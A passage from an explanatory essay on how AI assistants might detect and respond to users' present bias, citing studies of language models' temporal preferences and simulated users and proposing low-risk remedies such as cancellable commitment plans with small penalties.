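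These rates may not describe a settled preference. Reasoning step by step before answering increased present bias in a small model but made a somewhat larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models did not consistently become more willing to wait when the reward for waiting was larger or the delay shorter. Fitting a discount function to such answers produces a discount rate even if the model follows no rule about time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates discounting and limited planning together, but in its equations a model with a discount factor (δ) of zero behaves the same as one that looks only one step ahead.

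Some models also make choices that don't meet a user's needs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The small model they studied chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option came first. The most advanced models in the comparison chose the $20,000 in 95 to 100 percent of cases, so newer assistants may handle an explicit deadline well, but Ed's assistant would still have to find out about his bill.

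Instructions to be patient or impatient don't always work either. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, and only two models with reasoning abilities responded strongly in the right direction. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented. None of the models changed its choices when told that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues consider this a failure of personalisation, but an assistant that guessed a user's patience from her country could easily be wrong, because her country is weak evidence of whether she can pay her rent this week.

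Developers might test a lock or a nudge on simulated users before giving it to real ones. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes an early success in which GPT-3, given the backgrounds of real American survey respondents, produced answers that correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.94. But *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated behaviour also depends on prompt wording, option order and response format. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) used simulated participants to repeat twelve studies of how people use websites and apps, and found their clicks and reasons misleading.

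*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) is more relevant to value learners because it tested algorithms that infer a user's preferences. The results with people differed greatly from those with users simulated by GPT-4o. Simulated users might be even less suitable for testing a lock on wages. If they are as patient as the models above and have no bills to pay, nearly all of them will accept the lock, and the test will miss users like Ed.

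### Matching the remedy to the cause

An assistant can reduce the cost of misdiagnosis by starting with remedies that do little harm if it is wrong about the cause.

| Suspected cause | Remedy | Effect if the cause is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | show both sums and what the wait earns | she loses a few seconds |
| Distrust of the payer | guarantee the payment, or use an account she already trusts | the guarantee costs something but changes little |
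| Cash shortage | find a cheaper loan, or repeat the offer after payday | a present-biased user may spend the loan and owe more |
| Present bias over effort | offer a plan that she can choose and later cancel | someone who is suddenly busy has to cancel or pay a penalty |

Commitment suits effort better than money, because present bias is stronger for effort and a user can't borrow an hour to replace one that the assistant has committed. But Ann won't keep to the plan if she can cancel at any moment. On the day the work is due, she can copy 20 lines or put it off and copy 22 next week. She puts it off, because next week's 22 lines feel like only 19.8. The day before, she would still choose to copy the 20 lines on time. An assistant could therefore let her cancel for free until the evening before the work is due, and charge a small fee after that.

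Ann gains only the equivalent of 0.2 lines by postponing, so a penalty of one extra line, due immediately, would be enough to stop her. Someone with a sick child would gladly accept that penalty. For a user with a β of 0.75, next week's 22 lines count as only 16.5, so the penalty would have to be more than 3.5 lines. The assistant doesn't know a user's β in advance, but it can start with a small penalty, let the user decide after each missed plan whether to raise it, and drop the arrangement when the user no longer wants it.
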